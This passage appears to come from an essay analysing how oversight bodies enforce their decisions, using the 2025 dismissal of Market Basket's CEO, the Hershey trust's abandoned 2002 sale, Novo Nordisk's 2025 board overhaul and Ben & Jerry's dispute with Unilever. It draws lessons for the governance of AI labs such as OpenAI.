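At a meeting in January 2025 Demoulas asked each director whether they would fire him despite the company's results. Collins and Hachigian said they would, depending on the circumstances. Keyes didn't know, and said he might resign. That month Hachigian asked a friend of one of the sisters to stand by as interim chief executive. He and Collins also met a recently retired executive and asked whether there would be a walkout or boycott if anything happened to Demoulas. The executive doubted it. Hachigian took this to mean that Demoulas's lieutenants might try to start one but would fail.

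According to the testimony Laster cites, this was the lieutenant whom Demoulas had once asked about locking the doors. The directors could hardly have found a better-informed witness, but he was only one person and had left the company.

The reports changed in April, when Michael, a nephew of Demoulas who ran the deli and seafood departments, told the directors that the lieutenants were pressing store managers and others to be ready to "choose sides" if anything happened to the chief executive. The retired executive had heard the same. Hachigian later admitted that he had no way to judge these reports and had not tried to check them, and Demoulas argued that his nephew wanted to get ahead in the company. If the reports were true, the lieutenants were preparing sensibly, because a manager who hears that everyone will have to choose also learns that other managers have heard it, well before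 anybody has to take a risk.

Then, without telling the board, Demoulas had the company pay its 30,000 employees $15 million, about $500 each, in recognition of the events of 2014. The three directors concluded that he was securing the staff's support before a fight.

### Fifteen weeks of leave

The directors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and, through it, three public relations firms, and began work on suspension letters and press statements. On 16 May they formed an executive committee of themselves, with all the board's powers, to keep information from Demoulas and Bill Shea. Shea, the remaining director and Demoulas's closest friend on the board, objected that the committee seemed designed for this purpose.

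On 28 May 2025 Hachigian and Collins handed out the suspension letters in person. The committee had suspended Demoulas, his main lieutenants, his son and daughter, and his brother-in-law, all on full pay. They could not enter company property or talk to employees. Everyone most likely to organise a walkout left on the same day, before any of them could tell a store manager to start one.

The company announced that jobs, salaries, profit-sharing and ownership would not change and that the existing managers would run the 90 stores, as The Reading Post's *Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas Ousted by Board* (2025) reported. The board explained its action by citing "credible allegations" that Demoulas had begun to plan a work stoppage, in a press release that Blue Book Services' *Market Basket board suspends CEO amid investigation* (2025) reproduced. Demoulas called the investigation a "farcical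 cover for a hostile takeover", according to CBS News' *Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas suspended*.

Demoulas's publicist set up a website and a social media account that mocked the directors and Demoulas's sisters. The site also published their contact details, and death threats followed. Keyes told a reporter that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather burn the company down than not be in charge. Keyes admitted at the trial that he had heard this second-hand and couldn't say from whom.

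The two main lieutenants ignored the ban. They used temporary phones, visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, and waved at the security cameras. In July the board fired several executives, including Joseph Schmidt, whom Demoulas praised as "part of the heart and soul of the company" in GBH's *Without Artie T, Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025). The company also got a court injunction against the two lieutenants.

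On 1 August the Boston Globe printed an opinion piece by David D'Alessandro, a former insurance executive, that urged customers to boycott Market Basket. Demoulas's publicist had seen a draft and repeated his appeal on the campaign's account, although D'Alessandro testified that she had not wanted him to call for a boycott. Six days later the sisters removed Shea from the board.

Quinn Emanuel reported on 2 September, after interviewing the directors and 24 current and former employees. It concluded that Demoulas had at least condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout, slowdown and boycott. The firm had been working for the directors since the spring, so it was hardly neutral. Mediation failed, and on 9 September the three directors dismissed Demoulas without cause, which the bylaws allowed. The company sued the same day to confirm that his removal was valid.

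There was no walkout on the scale of 2014. Two weeks after the suspensions, the directors reported no disruption to the stores, according to The Boston Globe's *What's happening inside Market Basket?*. In December, a reporter for The Salem News (2025) saw 22 checkout lines running in one of the flagship stores and wrote that employees had kept working this time. Collins put annual sales at about $7 billion in April 2024, and Laster put them at almost $8 billion two years later. Both figures are rounded and not adjusted for inflation, so they rule out a collapse like the one in 2014 but not a small loss.

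### What had changed in eleven years

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares behind the dismissal | 50.5% | about 61% |
| New leadership | two outsiders | existing managers, then the finance chief |
| Executives loyal to Demoulas | joined or led the protests | on paid leave from the first day |
| What staff could expect | many feared a sale or pay cuts | a public promise that neither would happen |
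| Earlier revolt to copy | none | one that had worked, and that the company celebrated |

Ownership is the simplest explanation. In 2014 Demoulas and his sisters already had almost half the shares and wanted the rest, so a walkout had an obvious way to succeed: the other shareholders could sell to them. In 2025 he would have had to buy out his sisters. Collins valued the business at $4.8 billion or more, which puts their 61% at about $2.9 billion before any debts. Hachigian said the business was not for sale, according to CBS News. The sisters could still have taken Demoulas back to save the company, but employees had less reason to expect that.

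The promises to staff may have mattered just as much. In the earlier model, the break-even belief is c/(b + c + d). Suppose an employee loses 2 (c) if she stays at work and the dismissal fails, and 3 (d) if she walks out and it holds. In 2014 she also expects to lose 2 under the new leaders, so b is −2 and she stays at work only if she is at least 67% sure that the dismissal will hold. If she believes the promises in 2025, b is zero and 40% is enough. If she sees a 50% chance that the dismissal will hold in both years, she walks out in 2014 and stays in 2025. The numbers are made up, but the example shows that people could have acted differently without expecting anything different of one another.

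The simultaneous suspensions are harder to explain unless coordination matters. The handful of people suspended, out of 30,000, had almost no leverage of their own, and the drivers could still empty the shelves by striking. But someone has to say when a walkout starts, just as someone had to circulate the letter that OpenAI's staff signed. With the obvious organisers gone, a driver who was willing to strike could not tell when the others would.

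Putting Demoulas on leave first had a similar effect. By the time the board dismissed him, employees had watched one another come to work for almost fifteen weeks. Each ordinary week was public evidence that the next would be ordinary too. The full shelves also weakened the boycott, because shoppers now had to give up a convenient store solely to support the cause.

However, the lieutenants did reach employees. They toured the stores for weeks with a simple message, but nobody walked out to join them. Perhaps they came too late, or perhaps the staff no longer cared enough. There may also have been no serious plan for the board to disrupt. Demoulas's side always denied that there was one, and Laster had to decide only whether the directors honestly and rationally believed there was.

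The memory of 2014 poses a problem for the coordination account, because a successful revolt that everybody remembers should be an excellent focal point. The company had just spent a summer and $15 million reminding people of it, yet no second revolt followed. The directors remembered 2014 too, and they aimed most of their precautions at preventing another revolt. Their public accusation that Demoulas was plotting a walkout may also have weakened the precedent, since anyone who then walked out would have seemed to confirm it.

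Demoulas's campaign did little to make the board look weak. His side called the suspension a hostile takeover and later a coup, and both terms imply that the directors had seized power. Such language may persuade employees that the directors are wrong, but it gives them no reason to think the directors will lose. Downplaying, in the sense used here, would have meant telling staff that the dismissal could not last.

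An AI lab would find parts of the 2025 plan hard to copy. Grocery managers who had done their jobs for years could run the stores without Demoulas. At a lab, the people most loyal to the chief executive may also lead the research, so suspending them could cause the damage the board was trying to prevent. Market Basket's board also didn't face a rival offering to hire all of the company's staff at the same pay.

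### The case that the law decided it

The strongest argument for the legal view is that, in the years before his suspension, Demoulas could not keep directors he opposed off the board. He objected to each new director and refused to meet two of them beforehand. They joined anyway, because Delaware law let the holders of most of the shares appoint them by signing a document, without the agreement of any cashier or supplier. The same shareholders removed his allies in the same way. By May 2025, directors chosen by his sisters controlled the board, which controlled the payroll, the buildings and the company's lawyers.

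By the time of the trial, no one disputed that the directors' acts were legally valid. Delaware courts also ask whether directors used a valid power fairly, and Demoulas claimed that the directors had acted in bad faith to please his sisters. Under the business judgment rule, a court leaves a board's rational decision alone unless the challenger proves that most of the directors were biased, careless or acting in bad faith. Laster quotes a description of this standard from an earlier decision: "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". Demoulas did not meet his burden of proof.

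In the summer of 2025, anyone with a lawyer could have predicted that the chief executive would probably lose in court, and a store manager who locked the doors to support him would have risked dismissal. The courts also restrained the people trying to organise resistance, through an injunction issued before the case was over.

Even the events of 2014 can be read this way. Demoulas regained his job only by buying out his cousins, whose shares the law protected throughout. A trade publication that Fortune cited in July 2014 valued the company at $3.5 billion, which makes the cousins' 50.5% worth about $1.77 billion. They sold for $1.6 billion, about 10% less, after a revolt that had nearly bankrupted the business. On this reading, employees can make formal control expensive to keep, but anyone who wants it must still buy it from the owners.

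This argument explains who ended up owning the company better than any account of expectations does, but it explains the difference between the two dismissals less well. The cousins also had a majority of the shares and a board vote in 2014, and they could have kept owning the company with its shelves empty. They had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas but no legal means of making drivers deliver groceries. If the 2014 dismissal had gone as the 2025 one did, the same legal rights would have seemed decisive then too.

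A defender of the legal view can reply that people expect a dismissal to hold because courts are predictable. That is probably right, but it means the law works partly through what people expect.

### What the ruling added

Laster ruled on 20 April 2026, nearly eleven months after the suspension. By then the finance chief was running the company as interim chief executive, the directors were getting the information they had asked for, and the business was performing well. So employees were already coming to work without a court ruling.

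The ruling did settle who held the office. Boston 25 News reported that Demoulas had asked the court to reinstate him and wanted no money. A loss for the directors could therefore have put him back in charge. Ten days after the ruling, the board named as chief executive Chuck Casassa, a store manager who had started as a bagger in 1975, according to Granite Post's *Former Seabrook store manager named as new Market Basket CEO*. The board may have been waiting for the ruling, since a strong candidate would hesitate to take a job that a judge might give back to Demoulas.

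Demoulas decided not to appeal. His spokesperson told Boston 25 News that courts overwhelmingly favour boards, and that Demoulas would continue his efforts in other ways. A lawyer at Goodwin had already predicted that an appeal would be "a major uphill battle" (Goodwin, 2026).

In his ruling, Laster accepted that directors could form a committee to keep their plans from a colleague they reasonably expected to pass them on, though he warned that excluding a director for a long time could be unfair. He also accepted that Hachigian could rationally give up good publicity about 2014 to avoid strengthening Demoulas's position. Other boards may therefore consider how their company's public messages will affect their ability to enforce a decision later.

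*No Advance Notice Required*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the ruling as guidance on when a board can remove a chief executive without warning. In several Delaware cases between 1992 and 2007, judges had set aside boards' actions because the directors hid their plans from a chief executive who might have blocked them if warned. In one, the founder controlled over 70% of the votes and could have replaced the directors before they acted. Laster thinks those cases were wrong and are no longer good law. As he reads the current rule, directors may stay silent about what they will raise at a regular meeting, but they may not mislead a colleague about it.

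Delaware's Supreme Court has been less accepting of secrecy. In 2016 it warned against encouraging factions on a board to make "Pearl Harbor-like plans", and in 2021 it treated some of the older cases as sound rulings about deception. With 28% of the shares, Demoulas could not have replaced the directors, so his case did not test whether a board can use surprise against someone who could. If an AI lab's founder could vote out its overseers, they would need a firmer answer to that question before relying on surprise.

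## Hershey in 2002 and Novo Nordisk in 2025: foundations that used their votes

If an oversight body holds most of a company's votes, no founder or investor can vote it out. A charitable trust holds most of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation holds most of them at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Hershey trustees tried to sell the company in 2002 but gave up within eight weeks. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out seven of the company's twelve directors in less than four weeks.

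Neither body owned most of the shares. A company can issue two classes of share with similar claims on profit but different numbers of votes. If 25 of its 100 shares carry ten votes each and the other 75 carry one, whoever holds the 25 has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it held more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70% of the votes. A Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025), put its share of the votes at 77%. The Hershey trust held 32% of the shares and 77% of the votes in 2002, according to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), which reconstructs the attempted sale almost day by day.

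### A town defends its chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, had no children. They founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust nearly everything he owned, including his shares in his chocolate company. By July 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, with 57% of that in Hershey shares, so a few bad years for the company could have seriously hurt the school.

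The collapse of Enron had made the trustees nervous about relying so heavily on one company's shares. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises charities in the state, had reportedly urged them to spread their investments. The trust's deed gave them "full power and authority" over the portfolio and didn't require them to keep the shares. Milton Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*.

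On 25 July 2002, The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan to sell Hershey. Richard Lenny, the chief executive, told the staff with tears in his eyes. He also recorded a statement that he disagreed with the trust, and it went out on the internet every half hour. The trust had enough votes to replace the whole board that employed him.

Others soon joined him. The school's alumni association asked the attorney general to remove the trust's leaders, and six former trustees spoke against the sale. Residents held a "Derail the Sale" rally on 2 August, and a former Hershey marketing executive shaped the campaign's message. Both main candidates for governor also publicly opposed the sale, including the attorney general, Mike Fisher, whose office had wanted the trust to diversify.

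Fisher, unlike the residents, could sue the trustees. The beneficiary of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees mismanage it, but a charitable trust serves a purpose and has no such person, so the law lets the attorney general sue instead. Fisher argued that the ultimate beneficiary was the public, and that the trustees could not run the trust in a way that harmed the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits from the school but has no claim to any economic good the trust's investments do.

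On 4 September a local judge halted the sale, finding that a buyer would probably cut jobs. Legal experts told the newspapers that a higher court would reverse him. Philanthropy Roundtable still calls the handling of the case outrageous and says it turned basic principles of trust law upside down.

The bids arrived ten days later. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered $12.5 billion, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share. On the morning of 17 September, the Journal reported that only a handful of the 17 trustees opposed exploring a sale. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. The trustees then argued for ten hours and announced just before midnight that they had rejected every bid, by ten votes to seven.

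### What the failed sale cost

Hershey's share price gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought the sale was. It fell to $65 once the sale was off, and Wrigley's bid was worth about $89. If those were the only two possible values, a price halfway between them would mean investors saw even odds of a sale.

| Day in 2002 | News | Closing price | Implied chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Opposition begins to organise | $79.49 | 60% |
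| 5 August | Politicians and residents have come out against it | $72.37 | 31% |
| 26 August | Trustees contest the request to halt it | $76.80 | 49% |
| 4 September | Judge halts it | $72.51 | 31% |
| 17 September | Trustees meet | $73.81 | 37% |

These odds are crude, because the whole stock market was also moving and nobody knew in July what Wrigley would pay. If investors had expected a price of $80 a share, the implied chance of a sale on the last day would have been 59%. Either way, investors were not convinced that a sale would happen, even though the trustees had the legal right to sell. Hershey's share price also fell more between 29 July and 5 August, before Fisher had gone to court, than on the day the judge halted the sale.

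Klick and Sitkoff measured the cost with an event study, which separates a share price's reaction to news from its ordinary movements. They found that news of the sale raised the company's value by over 25% and that the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, or $67,000 for each resident of the town.

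They also treat the $2.7 billion as a loss to society, which is less convincing. A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would start by cutting jobs and closing old factories. Shifting money from workers' wages to shareholders doesn't make society richer. Klick and Sitkoff also accept that investors may have been hoping for a buyer who would pay too much, in which case the buyer's own shareholders would have borne part of the cost.

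The town's victory did not protect every job either. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

### How 77% of the votes lost

The trustees had already rejected the bids when an appeals court upheld the judge's order on 18 September. The order was only temporary, and the judge lifted it in October. The sale ended because it no longer had majority support among the trustees. Seven wanted to continue, and two more votes would have been enough. Because so few people were deciding, frightening or shaming a handful of them worked as well as defeating the trust in court.

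The trustees might have held out until Fisher's campaign for governor was over. He lost in November by almost ten percentage points, but his opponent had also opposed the sale. On 6 November the outgoing governor signed a law that made any future sale much harder. It required charitable trustees to consider a company's importance to its community. If the attorney general objected to a sale, the trustees would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was necessary. A week later, Fisher announced that ten trustees were leaving, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. The four new trustees all came from central Pennsylvania.

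The state had leverage and could even change the law, but its politicians used that leverage because voters cared, and voters cared partly because of what they had come to expect. Klick and Sitkoff observe that the trust's long ownership had led the town to assume it would keep control forever. "Our cash cow is safe," one of the campaign's organisers said afterwards. The trust had not needed to say it would never sell, because decades of ownership had given that impression. People had presumably taken jobs and bought houses on that assumption, so by 2002 they had far more to lose from a sale. The earlier model suggests that downplaying can slowly weaken an oversight body in the same way.

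Opposition to selling Hershey was only partly about money. August Memmi, a member of the local township's board of supervisors, told Florida Trend that residents took pride in the company's name and that without it "we lose a piece of our community". Even a buyer who guaranteed every job might not have satisfied him.

The trust's votes remained effective for other purposes. After the 2007 layoffs, the chief executive resigned and the trust replaced several of the company's directors. The trust could elect directors with its votes alone, but to sell the company it also needed a buyer who would wait, a court that would allow the sale and trustees willing to live among angry neighbours.

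### Novo Nordisk changes its board

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk used its votes for the easier of those two tasks. Wegovy's success had made Novo Europe's most valuable company in 2024, but it then lost much of the American market to Eli Lilly. In May 2025 the foundation pushed Novo's chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, to leave early, according to RTÉ's *Novo Nordisk chair and independent directors to exit in strategy dispute*. His successor, Mike Doustdar, began cutting 9,000 jobs.

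The foundation then sought to change the board, which it thought had been too slow to recognise the changes in the American market and to replace management. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the board had taken account of the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and decided to call a shareholders' meeting. The chair, Helge Lund, and six independent directors would not stand again. That left four directors elected by the staff and one other, Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not class as independent.

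The foundation nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well, for two or three years. He had been Novo's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Some investors disliked one man holding both positions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, said it would abstain but gave no reason. The California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the nominees, and the adviser ISS had recommended abstaining, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. One nominee, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the meeting.

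Even if every other shareholder had voted against the foundation, it would still have won by 77% of the votes to 23%. On 14 November the meeting elected Sørensen and three other new directors. In its report of the meeting, Novo Nordisk (2025) quoted his promise to look after the interests of "all shareholders of the company".

Novo's shares fell about 1.7% on the day of the announcement, a small drop for a company losing most of its independent directors. The shares had already fallen more than 40% that year and were down 51% by 10 November, though Novo had enough other problems to explain the further fall.

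Sørensen was still chair at the annual meeting in March 2026. In November the company raised its full-year forecast for adjusted sales and profit from a fall of up to 6% to between a 2% fall and 2% growth. The shares rose 4.5%, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* shows that adjusted operating profit for the third quarter rose 27%, but write-downs left the unadjusted figure 9% lower. The improvement is weak evidence on whether the foundation was right to change the board, because much of it came from a new Wegovy pill, under a chief executive whom the old directors had appointed.

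### Why nobody fought for the old directors

The outgoing directors could have refused to call the meeting and campaigned for their seats, but everyone knew they would eventually lose a vote. In the earlier model's terms, the foundation didn't need any other stakeholder's backing, so what the other stakeholders expected of one another made no difference.

This also explains why the foundation's modesty about its role did it no harm. *Ozempic maker faced with 'meltdown' as directors quit* (Macintyre, 2025) reports that the foundation says it appoints independent directors to "ensure an arm's length relationship" with the company. An investor could reasonably have taken this to mean that the foundation would not put its own chair in charge. Some shareholders may trust the foundation less for this mild downplaying, but its votes counted for just as much as before.

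The staff could still have caused trouble, because the foundation could not use its votes to make scientists work, but they had little reason to. The foundation publicly supported Doustdar and his plans, so employees kept the same managers, and the directors they had elected stayed on the board. The directors losing their positions were part-time, and few employees would have quit over their departure. At Hershey, by contrast, the chief executive himself had led the objections.

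Many investors also wanted change after losing half their money. Markus Manns, a fund manager at Union Investment, which held Novo shares, thought Sørensen was well qualified. The objections were mostly about his two roles, and no one proposed a rival slate for unhappy shareholders to unite behind. The dispute also didn't threaten a town or a factory, so politicians had no obvious reason to get involved.

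Danes are also used to foundations that own companies. One owns the brewer Carlsberg. B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026) reports that Novo's finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, found a new job in November 2026 as head of the Lundbeck Foundation, another foundation that owns drug and health companies. People who have seen such owners at work probably expect them to get their way.

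### Overseers who profit when investors do

Fried and Reiter argue that neither company should reassure investors in OpenAI. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The directors owe their first duty to shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes include providing a stable basis for the company's business and paying for medical research and charitable work. It provides the stable basis by keeping control, and its other purposes depend on Novo's profits. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable project because it is dangerous.

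They are concerned with what such overseers might cost investors, but the argument applies equally to whether people will obey an order. Investors had no reason to resist the foundation at Hershey, because the sale would have made them richer. They had little reason to at Novo, because the foundation also stood to lose from bad management. Neither case shows what investors would do if an overseer told them to give up billions of dollars for the public's sake.

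The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Hershey fits it less neatly than Fried and Reiter suggest. If the trust had really been running the company for profit, news that it was leaving should not have raised the share price by a quarter. Klick and Sitkoff describe how concern for the school's income made managers timid. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor was so worried about cocoa prices that he rationed the company's products and built silos to store beans instead of expanding to meet booming demand. Fried and Reiter allow for some costs of this kind. But they describe keeping money flowing to the school as the trustees' sole duty, which is hard to reconcile with the 2002 law requiring trustees to weigh the community's interests too.

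Hershey also shows that an oversight body can be defeated even when investors support it. The trustees had the votes, the deed, a rising share price and a $12.5 billion offer, but they still lost to opponents who mostly had no vote in the company. The children whose school stood to gain had no part in the fight, and the school's alumni association opposed the sale.

If an AI lab's overseers held back a profitable model, they would face different opponents from the Hershey trustees. Investors and staff with shares would lose money, while the people the decision protected might never know about it. The overseers would need a public official to take their side, as Mike Fisher took the side of those who opposed the Hershey sale. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation could do this, but their support might not be reliable. Fisher's office had encouraged the Hershey trustees to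 diversify only months before he sued to stop them.

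## Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2026: an independent board against its owner

Unlike Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who chose their own successors and could put a social mission ahead of the profits of its owner, Unilever. For about two decades, they settled their disputes with Unilever in private. In 2021 the two sides fell out publicly over sales in Israel, and by late January 2026 every independent director had left the board.

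### What each side could do alone

By 1999 Ben & Jerry's shares had lost nearly half their peak value. In April 2000 Unilever (2000) announced that the company's board had accepted its offer of $326 million. To win over the sellers, Unilever agreed to leave the company's social mission to a board it would not control. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the nine asked it to.

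Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the essential integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, to whom the whole staff reported. Food Online (2000) reported that two of the directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

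| Act | Who decided | What the decision still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an independent director | the other independent directors | the owner's formal appointment |
| Blocking a product, an advertisement or a use of the trademark | a majority of the board | a chief executive willing to stop |
| Dividing up charitable gifts | the board | the owner's money |
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | Unilever | consultation with one or two directors |
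| Running the factories, accounts and website | the chief executive | nothing, unless the board objected |

The independent directors could forbid many things, but they could carry out almost nothing themselves except talk to reporters. Their orders depended mostly on the cooperation of one stakeholder, the owner, and if the owner refused, their only recourse was to go to court.

### Twenty quiet years

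The board seems to have got its way fairly often at first. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would go against the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that ruled out genetically modified ones, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by the board's side and the charity the company funded. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

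The board's strength is hard to judge from this record. Suppose a public fight over the plant would have cost Unilever $20 million in lost sales and legal fees, and keeping the plant open would have cost $15 million. Unilever would then have given way even if it had been certain to win. Its concessions show that the board could make trouble, but not that anyone would have obeyed the board at a large loss to themselves.

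Silence probably preserved the directors' leverage, because they could threaten to make a quarrel public only while it was private. Once they carried out the threat, Unilever had already suffered much of the damage and had less to lose by resisting. But silence also let each side keep its own idea of what the agreement meant. Nobody had asked a judge whether the directors could sue in the company's name, or what would happen if Unilever ignored a veto.

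The board's existence was always public, and Unilever did not play it down. Its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said that the board was "not going away" and added, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." These public assurances were not enough to protect the board.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told the company's managers to plan an end to sales in the Israeli settlements there. The managers complied on paper that October with an amendment limiting the licence to "the State of Israel", but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live.

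On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, issued the announcement with a sentence the board had rejected, saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. Unilever then said it was glad Ben & Jerry's would stay. As at Arm China, outsiders had to decide which official statement to believe.

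Fried and Reiter say the board went ahead over Unilever's objections, while the board's side says Unilever supported the decision at first. Both may be right, since Unilever may have accepted leaving the settlements but not leaving Israel. Israeli law made it very hard for the company to leave the settlements and stay in Israel.

They also doubt that the board had the right to do this. They argue that the historical mission was about sustainability, charity and ingredients, and that the company's articles call it "nonpartisan". But the directors had at least a respectable case. The same articles mention injustice in "international communities", the company had campaigned on the Gulf War before Unilever bought it, and the board's veto expressly covered licensing of the trademark.

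The decision's opponents took it more seriously than anyone else. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days, but the company had also just published disappointing results, so nobody can say how much of the fall the decision caused. Zinger sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz told Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott.

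All this pressure fell on Unilever, which had not made the decision but could undo it. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business outright, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. He could then sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The board had not consented, but its veto covered acts of the chief executive, and Unilever had made the transfer itself. The board's best argument rested on another clause, which forbade Unilever to prevent the board from carrying out its duties.

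The directors voted 5–2 on 1 July to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. Unilever told Fortune (2022) that the deal "has already closed". In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to block it because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, according to Just Food. The merger agreement had stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. The judge still required proof, so the clause, which was meant to make enforcement quick, did not work when the board first needed it.

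### A chief executive who cooperated

The two sides settled in December 2022, and on paper the board regained some of what it had lost. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to spend at least $20 million over ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers.

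The dispute resumed in less than two years. Unilever refused to pay the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In December 2023 the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and Unilever blocked it. In February 2024 Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, told Bloomberg Television that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and that "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). This clearly downplayed the board's power, since it made a board with a legal veto sound like one that only offers opinions. But he said it nearly two years after Unilever had overridden the board, so it can't explain the override.

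The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They later added a complaint that Unilever had blocked a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration because it named him. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

Dave Stever, the chief executive, who had started at Ben & Jerry's as a tour guide more than thirty years earlier, tried to work with the board. According to the directors, a senior Unilever executive, Peter ter Kulve, told him in February 2024, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They also say his performance review criticised him for giving in to the board. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace him and gave them four days to respond, although the agreement required it to consult them in good faith. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

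If the directors' account is accurate, Unilever had found the easiest way to disable the board. It only had to show one manager, and any successor, the consequences of cooperating with the board. It could do that in private, without persuading thousands of people that the board was weak.

Unilever also stopped paying the foundation in 2025, after an audit dispute. The foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reported that the audit found weak financial controls, a finding the foundation disputes. By Fried and Reiter's reading, the agreement had guaranteed charitable giving for only about ten years, which had long since passed. In September 2025 the co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned, saying the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

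### New rules from a new owner

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's unusual governance would "not change as a result of the Demerger". Within about ten days it adopted a nine-year limit on directors' terms and counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By 23 January 2026 only two directors were left, both with links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

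The agreement barred the owner from removing independent directors unless most of them requested it. Magnum's side calls the new limits a lawful application of governance rules. The directors say that making a director ineligible amounts to removing them. They had also chosen a new colleague, Chris Miller, who had worked for the company for 17 years. They say that ter Kulve called the appointment "excellent news" and that, days later, Magnum cited the amended bylaws to keep Miller off the board.

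Each side claims to be keeping the agreement. In 2021 the board accused Unilever of violating the "spirit and the letter" of the agreement, and in 2026 Magnum told Just Food that it was acting in line with the agreement's "spirit and letter". A written rule is a weak focal point when both sides can cite it and a court needs years to decide who is right.

In the first substantial ruling, on 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reported that he found the agreement listed the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He accepted that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement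 gave the board. Anyone who had read in 2000 that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense would probably have expected the directors to fare better. The directors can still challenge the eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments.

Five days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. The directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Ben Cohen, the other co-founder, argued that the company had added them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. If the courts let the appointments stand, the board will keep its title and deal with many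 of the same issues, but its members will know how their predecessors left.

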